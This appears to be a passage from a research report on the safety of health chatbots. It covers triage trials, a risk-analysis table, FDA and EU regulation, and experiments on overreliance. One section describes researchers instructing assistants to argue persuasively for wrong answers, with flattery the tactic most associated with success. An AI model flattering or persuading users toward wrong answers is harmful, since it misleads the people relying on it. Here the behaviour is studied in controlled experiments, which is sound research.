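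Another weakness of that comparison is that the control group could search the web. The trial shows that chatbots were no better than search, but it had no group without any help, so it cannot show whether chatbots were better than no help. Many people in the control group also used the NHS website, and chatbots might compare more favourably in a country without such a trusted public source.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering this, because it recorded people's decisions both before and after they saw advice. Its 600 participants in Germany read real patients' descriptions of their own symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Advice from ChatGPT did not improve their choices, with 54.8% right before and 54.2% after. Advice from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, raised the figure from 53.2%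 to 64.5%. Lay people can therefore benefit from automated advice, at least when it comes from a good symptom checker.

Participants in that trial read a finished reply instead of chatting with ChatGPT, and the researchers had put the whole description into the question, so no participant could leave out a symptom. ChatGPT still did not help. Its advice may have been no better than the participants' own judgement, or they may not have known what to do with it. In separate interviews with 24 people, some said they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and some complained that the responses were generic.

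The Oxford participants were also acting out written cases. They were not in pain or frightened, and they earned £2.25 for taking part, so they may have read the replies less carefully than a patient would. A real patient can also answer questions that a written case does not cover. But unlike real patients, the participants had every important symptom written down in front of them. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed on written cases.

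The most common objection to the trial is that its models are old. Mahdi replied in Science News that the models were already so accurate that improving their medical knowledge would be difficult, and that the problem was their interaction with people. That is convincing for naming conditions, where the models had only about five percentage points left to gain, but much less so for choosing a course of action, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time. Even a user who followed their advice perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place. A model that judged urgency better could therefore help people even if the way they talk to it didn't improve.

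### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether the gap has narrowed. There is good evidence that chatbots can get more information from users by interviewing them first, but very little evidence on whether people now make better decisions.

The best evidence on interviewing comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either standard medical history questions or questions the model chose itself. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported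 getting from a healthcare provider. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions and the model's own.

This is encouraging for the first loss in the Oxford trial, where chatbots did not get the facts they needed. It is not evidence about the second loss, because the researchers scored the list from Google's chatbot and not what people understood or did next. Their study also had no group without AI, and only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. The chatbot did better than clinicians who read the same transcripts, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions.

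Ordinary chatbots still do not reliably question patients before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four cases that open with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The patient in the vomiting case had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

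The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" by listing emergency warning signs and asking questions. They also corrected dangerous plans, such as going to sleep, in 8 of the 9 conversations where the patient stated one. They did worse when the patient described a serious illness as something minor.

A short instruction to ask first and advise later cut the number of conversations that opened with self-care advice from 9 to 0. But the questions were still not good enough, because only one of the three models then asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The study is small, with one run of each case per condition and no human participants. For two of the cases, the researchers also used a simulated patient that gave short replies and answered only what the model asked, which avoids some of the excessive helpfulness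 of other simulators.

Doctors at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, saw a similar weakness when they gave chatbots cases in stages. According to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, the models jumped to conclusions and were wrong 80% of the time on limited early data, but did well with more complete information. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the researchers had switched off web search and reasoning. The versions people use might therefore do better.

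The format of a test can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test made the chatbot choose from four lettered options and prevented it from asking questions. They tested five newer models in that format and with messages written the way patients write, and blame the format for the failures. Their criticism is reasonable, but neither study shows what real people would leave out of their messages or how they would act on the reply.

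One finding from the ChatGPT Health study is still relevant to ordinary use. Hua and colleagues report that in borderline cases, the odds of the chatbot's advice shifting were 11.7 times as high (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6) when the message mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms. Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. People often pass on such remarks without meaning to mislead anyone.

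A small clinic study gives some reassurance about supervised use. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be up to about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and people at home have no doctor watching.

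A much larger trial could provide more evidence about unsupervised use. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and assigned them to the chatbot DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine. It compares their answers with their first guesses, so it could show whether either tool is better than no help. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public.

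## A use-related risk analysis for a health chatbot

The chatbots in the Oxford trial were already in public use when researchers observed people making errors with them. A developer could have predicted several of these errors without a trial by doing a use-related risk analysis, as device makers do.

The table below is this report's own illustration. It assumes a general assistant with no stated medical purpose and an adult at home who asks it about new symptoms.

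| User task | Possible use error | Potential harm | Critical task | Risk control | How to test the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to ask | Types a question during a stroke instead of phoning for help | Treatment starts late, with lasting disability | Yes | Reply to clear emergency signs opens with the local emergency number | Stage obvious emergencies and time how long users take to say they would call |
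| Describe symptoms | Leaves out how fast a headache began | Bleeding around the brain passes for a migraine | Yes | Assistant asks about onset before suggesting a cause | Users describe an illness they have had or watched on film; count the omissions that remain when the assistant gives its answer |
| Answer follow-up questions | Answers only the last of four questions | Assistant misses an emergency | Yes | Assistant asks one question at a time and repeats any the user skips | Compare users' answers with the facts of the case |
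| Read the possibilities | Remembers the familiar condition and overlooks the dangerous one | Wrong treatment, or none | Yes | Dangerous possibility comes first, with the sign that points to it | Hide the screen and ask users what the assistant told them |
| Judge urgency | Takes "see a doctor soon" to mean next week | Delay in an emergency | Yes | Reply names one place to go and a deadline | Ask users where they would go and when, in harmless cases as well as emergencies |
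| Act | Stays at home because a relative says it is nothing | Delay in an emergency | Yes | Assistant asks whether anything would stop the user from going | Contact real users a few days later |
| Return later | Does not come back when the pain gets worse | Nobody notices the decline | Yes | Reply names the change that should send the user to hospital | Hold a second session with worse symptoms |
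| Return later | Cannot find the old conversation and starts again | A few lost minutes | No | Search box for old conversations | Formative test |

Seven of the eight rows are marked critical, so that column is little help in setting priorities. The harm from misusing an autoinjector depends mostly on which step the user gets wrong, while the harm from a conversation about symptoms depends on the illness, which nobody knows yet. A chatbot's developer therefore has to rank situations as well as tasks, starting with emergencies that people tend to describe as something minor.

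The single "No" is correct only if the assistant asks all its questions again in the new conversation. The "No" for the pen cap also depended on an assumption.

The second row describes an error that a chatbot's design makes more likely. In *UX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte*, a talk on usability for AI-based medical devices, Engler (2026) points out that chat interfaces often lack affordances, the features of an object that show how to use it. A pen has a cap to pull and a button to press, but an empty text box doesn't show users that it matters how quickly a headache came on.

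Buttons can help, but they can introduce new errors if a model generates them during the conversation. Engler shows a mock-up in which a user writes that a headache has lasted two days. The assistant then asks how long it has lasted and offers one day, one week, one month or longer.

Testing with written cases, like those in the Oxford trial, makes the second task too easy. Engler proposes recruiting people who have recently seen a doctor. Participants write down their symptoms and the doctor's diagnosis, then use the symptom checker. Testers compare the checker's result with the diagnosis, which gives them an outside standard, and compare what participants typed with what they had written down to see what they left out. This method needs many more participants than a normal usability test, and it excludes people who rightly did not see a doctor.

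No simulation can test the sixth row well. A participant can say "I would go to hospital" without facing the things that might stop a real patient from going, such as having children asleep upstairs or no way to pay.

### Ranking the controls

For the omitted onset, the FDA's order of preference suggests roughly this ranking, from strongest to weakest:

1. Ordinary software withholds any explanation of a headache until the user has answered a fixed question about onset.
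2. A separate program reads each draft reply and blocks reassurance if the conversation does not mention onset.
3. The developer trains or instructs the model to ask about onset first.
4. The reply says that a headache that peaked within a minute needs an ambulance.
5. A notice under the text box says that the assistant can make mistakes and is not a doctor.

The placement of the second and third is debatable. Instructing the model is closer to staff training, which the FDA ranks low, even though it changes the design and so might seem to belong higher. A model does not follow instructions as reliably as a connector keeps out the wrong tube. In the July 2026 tests, telling models to ask questions first did not ensure that they asked the right ones.

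UpDoc, software for following up with patients between visits, already works somewhat like the first option. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Google's SymptomAI study suggests that a fixed script need not reduce accuracy, since standard questions did about as well as the model's own. The difficulty is coverage, because the software has to recognise "my head is killing me" as a headache, and somebody has to write the questions for every other complaint.

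The fourth and fifth options both give the user information, but the fourth is much better because it appears when the user needs it and describes something they can check. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends placing important information throughout the interface so that users get it at the right time. A standing notice looks the same in harmless and dangerous conversations, so it can't help users tell which kind they are in.

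Questions and warnings also have drawbacks. An assistant that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would never miss a brain bleed, but it would fill emergency departments with people who have migraines, and people would soon stop listening to it. The urgency test in the table therefore includes harmless cases.

### How specialists have adapted the process to AI

Medical device usability specialists have started to work out what AI changes. In *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology*, Stangenberg, Engler and colleagues (2024) went through the usability standard IEC 62366-1 and added advice on finding, assessing and reducing use-related risks specific to AI. The group included consultants and staff of Siemens, Philips and Stryker.

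Their paper is now the basis for an official companion to the standard, IEC/TS 62366-3. BSI's *Medical devices*, the British notice of the project, states that the companion will contain no requirements and is not for regulatory use. It was still a committee draft in autumn 2026, according to IEC's *Medical devices*.

It may also do little for chatbots. Engler, who edited the 2024 paper, distinguishes software that presents a finished result, such as a highlighted area on a scan, from software that reaches a result together with the user, as a symptom checker does. In August 2026 he said that the draft dealt mainly with the first kind and so far went only slightly beyond the existing standard. The gap is wider in risk management, where ISO (2026) published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine-learning devices that excludes language models and generative AI.

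The most usable list of AI-specific risks comes from a practical guide that Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises the seven risks it covers:

- People misread outputs, partly because they cannot see how the system reached them.
- They trust the system too much or too little.
- They adopt its recommendations uncritically, which researchers call automation bias.
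- They lose skills of their own.
- The technology puts them under stress.
- Use spreads beyond the stated purpose, or "indication creep".
- They make mistakes when the system changes or has several modes.

The guide is written mostly for hospitals, but several of the risks also apply to a person at home. If an assistant has always warned someone when a symptom sounded serious, that person will learn to assume that a symptom is safe when no warning appears. If an update then makes the assistant less likely to warn, the missing warning will mislead them even though they have changed nothing. The table above has no row for this error, which shows why a checklist is useful. Indication creep, in which people start using a product beyond its stated purpose, applies less well because a general assistant has no stated purpose.

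Mathias and colleagues recommend defining the users, the setting, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system. They also want makers to announce changes, provide a fallback for when the system fails, and watch for overreliance after release. They based these recommendations on standards, published research and discussions with experts, and plan to test them on real devices next. They do not yet have evidence that following the recommendations reduces harm.

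The FDA's 2025 draft shifts the focus from the model to what it calls the human-AI team. For some devices, this means testing whether users with the device do at least as well as users alone or with another device. The Oxford trial made nearly the same comparison, and its chatbots would not have counted as an improvement on a web search.

Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, report that under the draft a risk analysis should cover missing, unclear or misunderstood information, and users relying on the AI too much or too little. They suggest showing how confident the system is and requiring users to check its work when confidence is low. A radiologist can do this by looking at the scan again, but someone asking about a headache has nothing to check the answer against, so a public chatbot with low confidence should probably ask another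 question or make a referral.

FDA has been slow to finalize its draft AI guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, along with the human factors guidance that became final in May. Engler was still citing the AI guidance as a draft in August.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy, and asked for comments on how to assess these devices. The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics reports that in the FDA's examples, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, though both only provide information.

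Several issues the FDA raises closely match the table. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. It also raises the problem of conversations that start with general information and gradually turn into instructions, which a test that scores only the first reply would miss.

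The FDA would begin with automated tests of the finished product, including how soon it recognises an emergency, whether it asks follow-up questions, and whether it settles on an answer too early. A clinical check would follow, for which the agency lists five methods:

- running the product on past patients' inputs
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden
- having trained actors play patients
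- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients as they use it

For a chatbot aimed at the public, the choice of method matters because the first two cannot show what someone does after reading the reply, and a trained actor is unlikely to leave out a symptom by accident. Only a prospective study would reliably cover the second half of the table, but the FDA says not every device would need one.

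### Where assistants strain the process

An autoinjector has a short list of tasks, but people ask a general assistant about anything. A complete analysis of the assistant's uses is therefore impossible, and a developer could reasonably ask why it should start one.

The analysis does not need to cover every illness. The tasks in the table are the same for a headache, a rash or a swollen leg, because they describe the conversation, not the illness. For the illnesses, a developer can work backward from harm, as in fault tree analysis, by listing a few dozen emergencies that people often mistake for something minor and asking what a user might leave out in each case. The FDA makes a similar argument in its discussion paper, noting that medical training does not test doctors on every case they might meet.

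That comparison is weaker than it looks, because we can learn something about a doctor from an exam only through long experience of how doctors who pass it behave afterward. In the Oxford trial, a model's exam scores were of little use in predicting how people fared with it. A list of emergencies is still worth having, as long as the developer tests the chatbot on them with people and does not assume that good results on thirty conditions carry over to others.

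Chatbots also give different answers to the same prompt. Engler concludes that tests with around 15 users per group are not very reliable for chatbots, because repeating a test would give different results. He thinks developers would need enough conversations for statistical analysis, which would be too expensive to collect through observed tests.

He is right about the cost, but randomness in the model does not make 15 people any worse at finding problems. What matters is the overall chance that a conversation goes wrong, whether the variation comes from the user or the software. Suppose half of all users leave out the onset of a headache, and the assistant then fails to ask about it one time in 20. The error affects 1 conversation in 40, and 15 users have a 32% chance of showing it:

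1 − (1 − 1/40)¹⁵ ≈ 0.32

It is better to measure the two halves separately. With 15 people, it is practically certain that at least one will leave out the onset. The developer can then send that person's message to the assistant 300 times, without more participants, and should see about 15 failures. If the developer changes the design and sees no failures in another 300 runs, the rule of three puts the remaining rate for that message below 1%. With no failures in 30,000 runs, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. A device maker would need 30,000 people to reach that limit, but the chatbot developer needs only computing time.

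Those figures apply to one message, however. Another person will phrase the complaint differently, and the assistant may do better or worse with that wording. So the developer needs messages from many people, ideally a few hundred, and repeated runs of each. The runs also can't show whether readers understand the assistant's reply, which can only be tested with people.

Randomness makes a chatbot repair harder to confirm than a connector redesign. If a developer rewrites an instruction to fix a problem that affected one user in 10, and the rewrite changes nothing, there is still a 21% chance that none of the 15 people in a second test will encounter the problem. Developers can reduce this risk, too, by repeating the runs.

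Updates cause a related problem, because a test result describes a version that may be gone by the following month. Device law partly addresses this through the predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a maker sets out in advance which changes it will make and how it will assess them, and then does not need a new submission for each one. A chatbot's developer could voluntarily do the same, rerunning the stored messages for every critical task after each update and repeating the tests with people whenever the replies changed beyond a limit fixed in advance.

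Testing every update with people would take 780 participants a year for each user group, assuming one update a week and 15 participants per test. That would be a serious expense for a small company but a minor one for a firm with hundreds of millions of users.

Small companies that build on another company's model have another problem, because the supplier may change the model without telling them. Innolitics suggests rerunning tests every night to catch such changes, and negotiating for fixed versions and advance notice of changes.

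This only works if the maker has decided what counts as passing. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticises the FDA for discussing test methods before explaining how a maker should set requirements for a product with such varied outputs. For a health chatbot, some requirements are easy to write, such as "asks about onset before naming a cause of headache", but a requirement for a good explanation is much harder to write.

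Nearly everyone might use a general assistant, but the FDA's test for distinct user groups still helps. A developer could start with adults asking for themselves, parents asking about a child, people who take regular medicines, people writing in a second language, and people who read with difficulty. At 15 per group, that makes 75 participants. The list is debatable and will leave some people out, but the usual alternative is to test with people who are easy to recruit, and they tend to be younger and better educated than the people most at risk.

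The last difficulty is that some developers say their assistant is not for medical use. This disclaimer does little for safety, because medical use is still reasonably foreseeable, though it is much more effective as a legal argument. Innolitics reports that, under the FDA's discussion paper, an instruction would still count as an instruction if the assistant added a line such as "talk to your doctor".

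### Who has to do the analysis

In the United States, the developer of a general assistant probably doesn't have to do a use-related risk analysis. The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on what the maker intends them for. Congress narrowed that definition in 2016. The exclusions include healthy-lifestyle software unrelated to disease and some software that supports professionals' decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither exclusion obviously covers telling a member of the public that a headache is a migraine. But a developer that never offers its product for diagnosis can argue that the product is not a medical device, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA.

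Chatbots made for health are harder to classify. A company that offers a product called ChatGPT Health should expect health questions. Yet the US health department told MedTech Dive in the same report that the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI, so these products are on the market without FDA authorisation. Whether they need it depends on what each function does. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency left this question open, and formal policy could be months or years away.

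Sources disagree about the count of zero. Innolitics, which treats UpDoc as a device with a language model inside, says the FDA cleared it in December 2025. The two accounts may differ only over whether a chatbot built around a fixed protocol counts as generative AI.

The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters disagree. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants software outside the legal definition to stay outside (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that hospitals' and doctors' groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety of AI devices because those companies are best placed to evaluate them. Generation Patient, a patient group, told MedTech Dive that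 it wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Only Generation Patient's proposal would clearly cover the assistant in the table.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines much as the device standards do. A use-related risk analysis would be a natural way to meet this requirement.

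The duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI-based medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale and systems for triaging emergency patients. Both categories depend on the purpose that the provider states, so a general assistant whose maker rules out medical use is mostly exempt, even though medical use is a foreseeable misuse. Providers of the most capable general models must separately assess systemic risks, but that duty concerns harm on a very large scale and does not require anything like the table above.

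The Act of 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Makers of medical devices do not yet have this duty under either timetable.

### The top health technology hazard of 2026

Patient safety specialists are already warning about chatbots without waiting for regulators. ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical equipment and investigates incidents, publishes a yearly list of the top ten health technology hazards. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks chatbots first for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of computer systems and counterfeit medical products. A broader entry on AI in health care topped the 2025 list.

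ECRI's main example is a test in which it asked a chatbot whether staff could put the return electrode for electrosurgery, the pad that carries current safely out of the body, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said yes, and following that advice could have burned the patient. This is a plain question that a nurse might ask, but an analysis limited to the public asking about symptoms would not have included it.

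The ranking rests on expert judgement. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* lists the inputs as surveys of ECRI's members, published research, laboratory tests and incident investigations. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* adds that ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which need not be those that cause the most frequent or most severe incidents. Chatbots' first place therefore does not mean they injure more patients than misconnected tubes, which came fifth and have killed people. ECRI tested only general chatbots, not health versions such as ChatGPT Health, so the ranking does not show whether those are safer.

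"Misuse" is an odd word for this, since most of the people ECRI has in mind are asking ordinary questions of a product that answers them. ECRI's advice is also aimed mainly at users, who are told to learn the tools' limits and always check answers with a knowledgeable source. It asks hospitals to train their staff and audit the tools, which they can do. But a person at home at night with a bad headache would have to phone a doctor to check an answer, and they may have asked the chatbot to find out whether they needed to call one.

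## Experiments on people who follow wrong AI advice

ECRI's advice to check a chatbot's answers works only if people can and will do so. Several research teams have tested this by planting errors in an assistant's replies. People usually accepted a large share of the errors, often more than half.

### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Researchers can measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and underreliance as the share of right outputs that they reject. The Oxford participants showed something like underreliance when they left out correct conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. A developer needs both figures, because persuading everyone to ignore the assistant would cut overreliance to zero.

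The accuracy of users' final decisions can't replace these two measures. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Trusting users accept every answer, so they are right 900 times. Sceptical users reject 90 of the right answers and 90 of the 100 wrong ones, so they are also right 900 times (810 + 90). Both groups are 90% accurate, but overreliance is 100% among the trusting users and 10% among the sceptical ones. If the wrong answers are dangerous, the trusting users are much worse off.

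Asking people how much they trust the assistant doesn't work either, because their behaviour can change while their stated trust stays the same. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people accepted more wrong answers from an assistant that asked them questions first, although they reported no more trust in it.

The overreliance rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that users accept, is a poor guide to harm unless researchers also count the wrong answers. If an assistant gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and users accept 80 of them, the rate is 80%. A better model might give only 50 wrong answers in 1,000, but users who have learned that the assistant is usually right might accept 95% of those, or about 48. The overreliance rate would rise even though users accepted fewer wrong answers.

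| | Old model | Better model | Better model, three times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 48 | 143 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 95% | 95% |

With the same amount of use, the better model does about 40% less harm, even though overreliance has risen. But people tend to use a better model more. If use grows by about 68%, users again accept 80 wrong answers, and if it triples, they accept 143. Each question is still safer than with the old model, so whether things have improved depends on whether one counts harm per question or in total.

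OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that overreliance probably increases with a model's capability and reach, as mistakes become harder to spot and general trust grows.

### Medical answers that readers could not judge

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, also published in NEJM AI), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. A language model answered the same questions, and four physicians judged the accuracy of each of its answers. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then ran three experiments, each with about 100 lay people, using 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

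When participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Another group rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also said they would probably follow the less accurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful, and would seek medical care as a result, even though they did not need it.

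The study shows that lay readers are bad at telling good medical answers from poor ones, but it does not measure a rate of overreliance. Participants judged answers to strangers' questions and had no decision of their own to make. Physicians rated each answer yes, maybe or no, and the "low accuracy" group included answers with one yes and three maybes, so some answers in that group may have contained no definite error. The doctors' answers were short forum posts, some hasty and hard to follow, so matching them was not very difficult.

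### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people did with wrong answers from an AI. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

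In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People with access consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

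The 79.8% overstates how much damage the assistant did, because many people would have made the same mistake without it. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and people with the faulty assistant available got 68.5% wrong, so it added about 14 percentage points. A test that records only how many errors people accept can't distinguish errors the assistant caused from errors people would have made anyway.

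In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The experiment did not test the bonus and the feedback separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

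### How a good record makes errors more persuasive

People use the same assistant repeatedly, so they have a chance to learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant and answered those again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. In some groups, participants found out the correct answer after each conversation.

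The most demanding version had 420 students, about half of whom talked to GPT-4.5 while the rest saw only a one-line hint. For each student's last conversation, the researchers chose the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded to abandon the correct answer.

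| Assistant's first four answers | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not learn to distrust an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier version without feedback, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as less accurate, but they followed it just as often.

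The 67% figure is more worrying for developers of good assistants, because these students had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it later got something wrong. In the worked example above, the assumed rise in overreliance from 80% to 95% reflects the same effect.

A further experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. GPT-5 persuaded people in 90% of final conversations if its four earlier answers had all been right, and in 55% if only half had been. For human advisers, the earlier answers made little difference (51% and 45%). In first conversations where people disagreed with their adviser, GPT-5 changed their minds 83% of the time, compared with 50% for humans. People seem to begin with high trust in an assistant and lower it only when they find out about mistakes.

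These rates are probably higher than for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers instructed the assistants to be as persuasive as possible, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. The one-line hints, which gave a wrong answer with no argument, changed 16% to 19% of answers without feedback. An ordinary wrong reply with an explanation probably has an effect between those of the hint and the full conversation.

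Jones and colleagues also explain why users rarely get the kind of feedback that helped here. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and questions about history or a relationship may never have a settled answer. Feedback on health advice can even be misleading. Someone who goes to bed with a migraine after a chatbot's reassurance will wake up thinking the chatbot was right, even if the reply was a lucky guess.

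### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether the content of a reply could help people spot errors. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no style questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Its replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

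| Theta's reply | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.8% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 26.6% | 68.2% |
| With both | 20.1% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so not all of this agreement was due to Theta. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong, while sources reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points.

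Sources would probably help more if people read them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers when they opened a source, compared with about 76% when they ignored the links. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more credible.

Which format is best depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got about 74% of the questions right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could well be true of a question about a medicine dose, but not of a trivia question.

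Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One reply included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by figures showing that about half do. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This might help, but only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one. A developer that made its model's explanations more consistent without making them more accurate could also increase overreliance.

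Checking a claim against retrieved text may be safer than reading an AI's explanation of it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that on claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who saw only retrieved passages were right 54% of the time. The passages misled people less than the wrong explanations did, though they also helped less than correct explanations would have.

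### Warnings, hedging and answering first

In their review of earlier research, Zheng and colleagues report that wording such as "I'm not sure" can make people rely less on an assistant's answers. But a model can be confident and wrong, and hedging elsewhere doesn't help with those errors. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that hedging may increase overreliance, because people come to trust an assistant that seems cautious, and that they may stop noticing the hedges over time.

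Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They committed to an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw plain advice. Others saw one of these versions:

- advice that ended with a reminder to verify it
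- advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red
- an argument for an answer that did not state the answer itself

The researchers took cases where participants had first disagreed with the advice, and divided the rate at which they switched to helpful advice by the rate at which they switched to unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice, and a higher ratio is better. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting and withholding the answer mostly made people rely less on the advice in general. Highlighting also led to worse ratings from users, and withholding the answer made them take much longer.

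The simplest remedy, a reminder, did best, which is surprising because device makers regard warnings as the weakest kind of control. However, Bo's participants saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to begin ignoring it with longer use. Other evidence is less favourable to warnings. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Jones's students had also read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

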